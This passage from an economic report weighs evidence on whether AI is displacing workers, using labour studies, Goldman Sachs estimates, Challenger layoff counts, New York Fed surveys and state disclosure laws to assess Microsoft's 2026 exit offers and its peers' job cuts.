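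Junior employment started to fall in early 2023, which is surprising because few firms had had time to automate much by then. The researchers suggest that managers were hiring less for work they expected AI to do soon, though they can't confirm this with their data.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked much the same question in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) and found no effect. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that included software developers, accountants, HR professionals and customer support specialists. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. On average, workers who used chatbots had the same earnings and hours as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2%.

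Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the US, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting chatbots weren't responsible. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff at about the same rates as others. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Danish employers can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones, so employment law is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

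The main weakness of the Danish study is that it ended before most workplaces had agents that could complete long tasks. A comparison between firms could also miss an effect if firms without chatbots were cutting junior hiring too, because they expected to use AI later.

### Goldman Sachs's estimates

As of June 2026, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI was reducing US employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 130,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of the US total. They see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. They also find that industries using more AI tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. This relationship is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

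Goldman also estimates that construction work connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would if it had followed the general construction trend since 2022. So far, building AI infrastructure has had a bigger measurable effect on hiring than replacing office workers with AI has. But the building jobs end when the data centres are finished, and a graphic designer who loses work can't easily become an electrician. Lichtenberg also warns against subtracting Goldman's count of layoffs that companies blamed on AI from the construction figure, because the two measure different things.

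Goldman expects much larger effects eventually. In June it raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that AI could displace to over 9%, or about 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). At the current rate of 11,000 a month, losing that many jobs would take more than a century. The comparison is rough because the monthly figure is net, but the forecast clearly depends on AI displacing people much faster than it does now.

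Goldman thinks recessions could bring this acceleration. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved layoffs due to automation for downturns. Lichtenberg (2026) also reports, in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, that in November the bank expected the current job market of little hiring and little firing to last another year. Microsoft made its exit offer while its revenue was growing by 19%, so if it was cutting jobs because of automation, it was acting earlier than companies usually do.

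### Why the results differ

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | US | US | Denmark |
| Data end | June 2026 | Early 2025 | December 2024 |
| Sign of AI's influence | Exposure of the occupation | Firm advertised for someone to introduce AI | Worker used chatbots, or employer encouraged them |
| Main result | Workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs 19% behind | Junior employment at adopters about 9% behind | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |

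A firm that hires someone to build AI into its work has probably changed more than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies of firms that adopted AI. The American data also run slightly later, and Hosseini and Lichtinger classify workers by the seniority of their jobs, so the junior workers in their study are not necessarily young.

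Averages across all ages show little of what is happening to young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs in 2022. A 19% shortfall in that 57% amounts to about 1% of everyone in the sample. Young people could therefore have real trouble finding these jobs while total employment looks healthy.

Studies that look only for layoffs will also miss most of the change, because both American teams found that employers were mainly hiring less. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hyman and others that found tentative evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI in California.

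### What this implies for Microsoft

Among Microsoft's occupations, software engineering has the best evidence that AI raises output, and there are signs that young people find it harder to enter. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers in general. This fits the slowdown in junior hiring that Satya Nadella described in November. It does less to explain why Microsoft would pay experienced engineers to leave, because neither American study found a comparable decline among experienced workers.

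Customer service and marketing are the other Microsoft occupations where Goldman sees weaker employment. But Microsoft left at least some of its marketing staff out of the offer, and it may use contractors for much of its customer support. The offer reportedly included finance and HR staff, for whom the evidence of job losses is thinner. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on accountants or HR professionals, though AI has improved a great deal since 2024. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions an October memo in which Goldman warned that AI's effects had spread to industries such as finance and administrative services. But AI's effects on workers at banks and outsourcing firms may not be a good guide to its effects on Microsoft's own finance and HR staff.

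The 24% increase in pull requests allows a rough estimate of how many engineers Microsoft could do without. If finished software also increased by 24%, Microsoft could produce the same amount as before with about 19% fewer of the engineers who use the agents. But the GitHub developers completed 150% more pull requests and released only 30% more software. At that ratio, 24% more pull requests would mean about 5% more software, and Microsoft could do without about 5% of these engineers.

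That is close to the highest uptake Microsoft expects, but the match may be a coincidence. The ratio comes from public projects, many of the people eligible for the offer aren't engineers, and the calculation assumes that Microsoft doesn't want any more software than it makes now.

Some of the evidence that AI is displacing workers also fits the explanation that companies are cutting payroll to fund AI. Suppose a company spends heavily on AI and freezes hiring to protect its profits. Hosseini and Lichtinger could count it as an adopter, and its junior employment would fall even if AI did none of the juniors' work. The funding explanation can't account for the whole pattern, because most adopters aren't building data centres on Microsoft's scale, and the gap in the ADP data remains when technology firms are excluded. But Microsoft is one of the few companies spending enough to make that explanation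 plausible.

Microsoft is also far from a typical employer. Only 25% of US workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg cites, so a national average mostly describes workplaces that don't use it. Even among adopters, if junior employment falls 9% behind on average, it may fall 30% behind at one firm and grow at another. Nobody can tell from the average which of these firms Microsoft resembles, or why its managers chose the employees they did for the buyout offer.

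Microsoft has the records to check whether the teams that used AI agents most were also the ones that stopped hiring or received the exit offer. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used similar data when they combined engineers' use of agents with HR records. The company doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

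## Whether companies' explanations for job cuts can be trusted

Until Microsoft publishes such a comparison, outsiders have to rely largely on what its executives say. That would be a problem at any company, because managers can benefit from attributing job cuts to AI or from denying that AI played a part.

In early 2024, Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history. For example, machine learning let salespeople put together proposals without asking pricing experts for help. But a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Fortune (2024) called this an "AI two-step" because companies want to show investors that AI helps them do more with less, but don't want to frighten people by linking it to lost jobs.

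### Reasons to credit AI, and to deny it

A chief executive who says AI has made a team more productive sounds better than one who admits to hiring too many people or losing customers. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks companies have announced many cuts to "impress" investors. He told the Financial Times that he hadn't seen compelling evidence that they were automating much work. The Irish Times (2026), which republished the article, reports that many of the layoffs are at software companies whose share prices had fallen in an AI-driven sell-off. Those companies have a particular reason to show that they are moving towards AI.

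Executives hoping for a higher share price are often disappointed. The Financial Times found that fewer than half of the past year's announcements led to a rise the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, shares of companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq. This doesn't show that investors disbelieved the companies, since many were already struggling. Executives may pay more attention to successes such as Block and Cisco, whose shares rose significantly.

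Other companies prefer not to blame AI. When the software company HubSpot laid off about 660 people, its chief executive told staff that the cuts were "not driven by AI-related efficiencies". According to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, she also said that the company's new focus on AI meant it had to move faster. Like Microsoft's denials, hers does not rule out AI as an indirect cause. Andy Challenger, an executive at a firm that tracks layoffs, said in a 2025 HR Dive article that some companies avoid mentioning AI because they "don't want press on it".

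A company that sells AI tools may also worry that attributing job cuts to AI would put off the customers' employees who have to use the tools.

Managers can also choose between explanations without lying. Suppose a support team of 50 gets 10% fewer calls because sales have fallen, and AI lets each person handle about 10% more. The company cuts five jobs. Either change alone would justify the cut, so the company can truthfully name whichever it prefers.

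### How many cuts employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count of job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help departing staff find new jobs. US-based employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in the firm's monthly *Challenger Report*. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%.

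The table combines those figures with the totals through July from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The row for August to October is the difference between the two.

| Period | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
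| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI has roughly quadrupled in a year. This is partly because total announced cuts fell 41% from 2025, when they were unusually high because the US government was cutting its own workforce. But the number of cuts attributed to AI also rose by 160%.

The share of job cuts that employers attribute to AI changes too much from month to month to reflect what AI can do. It reached 40% in May, when employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI, according to the *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month. In October it was 3%, although AI had not become less capable. The monthly figure depends heavily on which large employers announce cuts and how they explain them.

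November's increase came largely from consumer-product makers and insurers. Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and named AI among its reasons. Challenger counts cuts when employers announce them, so the November total can include jobs that will last several more years, and some announced cuts never happen.

Challenger takes its information from sources such as public statements and government filings. The main categories it published for the first half of 2025 add up to about 98% of the total, which suggests that it assigns each cut a single reason. If so, an employer with three reasons for a cut would be counted as having one.

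The number of job cuts attributed to AI can depend heavily on how companies word their announcements. In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed only 75 cuts explicitly to AI, but about 20,000 to technological changes such as automation. Andy Challenger suspected that some of the 20,000 were AI cuts, because companies were using the phrase "technological update" more often. By the end of the year, the AI total was 54,836. AI coding agents improved a lot in those months, but such a sudden jump probably also reflects a change in how companies described their cuts.

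More importantly for Microsoft, the AI category mixes two of the explanations for its exit offer. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April notes that technology companies often cited "AI spend and innovation" when they announced cuts. Andy Challenger said that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing individual jobs. A company that cuts staff to buy chips can be counted in the same category as one whose software has taken over the work, so the 142,393 total can't show how common either is.

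Challenger counts voluntary severance and buyouts as a separate category, and recorded 9,295 such cuts in April, the month Microsoft announced a retirement program for which an estimated 8,750 people were eligible. The similar figures suggest, but don't prove, that Challenger counted everyone eligible. If so, it recorded more than three times as many cuts as the 2,600 or so departures that followed. It can't have counted all 60,000 people eligible for the October offer, because its total for all employers that month was 43,994. It also doesn't seem to have attributed the offer to AI, since it listed AI as the reason for only 1,265 cuts in October.

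### What employers say in surveys

Employers have less reason to impress investors or reassure staff when they answer a survey, because the researchers publish only combined results. Each August, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they use AI and how it has affected their workforce. In 2026, 4% of the service firms using AI, and no manufacturers, said they had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, according to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

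That was up from 1% a year earlier, but the New York Fed (2025) had reported 10% for 2024. Many more firms now use AI, so the answers are easier to compare as shares of all service firms.

| August survey | Service firms using AI | AI users that laid off staff because of it | As a share of all service firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 61% | 4% | 2.4% |

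On this measure, layoffs because of AI were about as common in 2026 as in 2024, even though more than twice as many firms were using it. A few firms' answers can shift percentages this small, so neither the fall in 2025 nor the rise in 2026 means much on its own.

AI affected hiring at more firms, but in both directions. About 15% of the service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, and 13% had hired more. Over a third had retrained staff. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, thinks AI has helped companies manage with less hiring than usual, but she doesn't find their big layoff announcements credible.

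The survey counts firms, not jobs, so a bank that laid off 5,000 people would count the same as a shop that laid off two. Most of the firms have also invested little in AI. Only about 5% of service firms called it a major strategic investment, and at the median AI-using service firm, 17% of workers used it. Microsoft is too different from these firms for their answers to explain its motives, but they suggest that across companies as a whole, AI layoffs are much rarer than the headlines imply.

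National data point the same way. In July, when AI was the most commonly cited reason for job cuts for the fifth month in a row, new claims for US unemployment benefits fell to their lowest weekly level since 1969. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, said that stories about AI replacing workers en masse didn't match the data. But the cuts attributed to AI in the first seven months of 2026 came to less than 0.1% of US jobs, so national figures would barely show them even if every announcement were accurate.

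Four in ten employers told the World Economic Forum that they expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks. In a February 2026 working paper that The Irish Times cites, executives in the US and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by just 0.7% over three years. Both findings could be right if many employers expect to cut a few jobs each.

### What employers put on official forms

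US law generally requires large employers to warn workers and officials before a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers in these notices whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoff. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

In almost a year, New York received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None listed AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. That was still true in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act*.

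In 2025, employers nationwide attributed about 5% of announced job cuts to AI. If New York had matched that share, employers there would have attributed the layoffs of about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers to AI, or some 35 notices of average size. The count of zero is therefore surprising and may mean that some employers cite AI in public but not on the form. It would be less surprising if a few large companies accounted for most of the national total and had few layoffs in New York.

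The form also discourages disclosure. New York added the question without amending the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it. They may also be unsure whether to tick the box if AI was only one of several causes. A company that laid people off to pay for data centres could honestly leave the box unticked, because no technology had automated their work.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill into law on 30 September 2026 that covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other technology that replaces or automates jobs. Employers will have to describe the work they are automating, and the state will publish a summary every quarter, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the size of layoff covered and the penalties stay the same. The law takes effect in July 2027, according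 to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

Even if well enforced, this rule would miss much of what matters in Microsoft's case, because it doesn't cover cuts made to pay for AI and probably doesn't cover people who volunteer to leave. Researchers have found the clearest effects of AI in hiring. An earlier version of the bill would have made employers report when they stopped hiring because of AI, but legislators removed that requirement and instead asked the state to report on AI and hiring by 2028.

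Connecticut has had a similar disclosure rule since October. Washington, Microsoft's home state, isn't among the three states Giella lists. A bill in Congress would make companies throughout the US report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

### How other companies explained their cuts

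Microsoft's peers have given very different reasons for reducing their staff.

| Company | Cut or offer | Explanation | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 8,000 jobs, 2026 | The cost of AI infrastructure | Funding |
| Oracle | 21,000 jobs, 2026 | More investment in AI | Funding |
| Amazon | About 30,000 jobs, 2025–26 | Company culture, for the first round | Restructuring |
| Google | Buyouts for some US teams, 2025 | An exit for staff who didn't fit the strategy | Restructuring |
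| Block | 4,000 jobs, February 2026 | Smaller teams can do more with AI | Displacement |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that the company's job cuts were a direct consequence of its spending on AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). No other head of a large technology company in the table said as plainly that jobs were cut to fund AI infrastructure. His statement is fairly credible, because employees are unlikely to welcome hearing that their colleagues lost their jobs to pay for data centres. But investors worried about Meta's spending may have liked it more, and Zuckerberg would have known that his remarks could reach them.

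Meta's other cuts in 2026 show why one explanation shouldn't be applied to all of a company's job cuts. In January it cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division, which works on virtual worlds, because it was shifting money to AI devices, not because AI could do those jobs.

A former Oracle strategist who lost her job, whom the Financial Times calls Lindsay, thinks AI was meant to replace her. She said staff were "pressured" to use AI and that the company was using them to train a replacement. But the article attributes the cuts to increased investment in AI. Both explanations could be true of her job if Oracle wanted to save her salary and also believed that software could do some of her work. Lindsay is in a legal dispute with Oracle, which didn't respond to the newspaper, so the reason she lost her job remains unsettled.

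In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. In October, after announcing the first 14,000 job cuts, he told investors that they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and blamed the company's culture instead. The two statements are compatible, since the first is a forecast and the second concerns a particular layoff. It was too early to speculate on the precise role of AI in Amazon's cuts, according to a commentary published by Vanderbilt Law School.

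Google's buyouts most resemble Microsoft's offer, and neither company said that AI had taken over the volunteers' work.

Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, made the strongest claim that AI was replacing workers. He said that "a significantly smaller team" using the company's own tools could "do more and do it better". Block cut close to half of its staff. Evidence from coding tools suggests that Microsoft might be able to do without roughly 5% of its engineers, a far smaller share, so AI's measured effects can't easily explain Block's whole cut. Dorsey may have expected the tools to improve, or Block may already have had more people than it needed. Block's sales and service quality over the next year or two will be better evidence than his announcement.

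Customer support offers more convincing cases, because a company can count how many questions its software answers. Salesforce cut 4,000 support jobs in September 2025, and Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, cites this as an example of AI already affecting such roles. She also says company boards increasingly order managers to automate customer service. Such an order shows that a company wants to automate the work, but it may not succeed.

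The Swedish payments company Klarna slowed its AI-driven job cuts after concluding that they had gone too far, according to a May 2025 Bloomberg report that HR Dive cites. The case shows that a company can sincerely credit AI for job cuts and still overestimate how much work AI can do.

### Did the biggest spenders cut the most?

If companies are cutting payroll to pay for data centres, one might expect those whose spending is growing fastest to cut the most staff. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in June. Some of the figures in that total include finance leases and others don't. Microsoft's forecast at the time made up about a quarter of the total.

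Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the most useful comparison with Microsoft because it is similar in size and increased its capital expenditure at almost the same rate. Excluding finance leases, Alphabet's capital expenditure rose by 74% in 2025, from $52.5 billion to $91.4 billion, while its headcount rose by about 4%, to roughly 191,000. Microsoft's capital expenditure on the same basis rose by 79% in fiscal 2026, while its headcount fell by about 2%.

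So a large increase in spending doesn't force a company to shrink its workforce, though it may encourage cuts at companies with weaker profits or more staff than they need. Meta's cuts, which Zuckerberg linked directly to its spending, fit that possibility. So do those at Atlassian, a much smaller software company, which announced 1,600 job cuts in March and said the savings would go towards its AI spending, according to The Irish Times. But Block made the deepest cut in the table without building data centres on anything like Microsoft's scale.

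Adding Oracle gives five large data centre builders, which is too few to establish a pattern. If someone ranked them by growth in capital expenditure and then by the share of staff they cut, the two rankings would match exactly by chance once in 120 tries, because there are 120 ways to order five companies. They would match exactly, or with one neighbouring pair swapped, about once in 24 tries, and a looser match could easily be a coincidence.

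Even if job cuts perfectly matched the pace of AI infrastructure building, the cause would be uncertain. The companies building fastest may also be using AI most heavily in their own offices or abandoning the most old products, and any of these could lead them to cut jobs.
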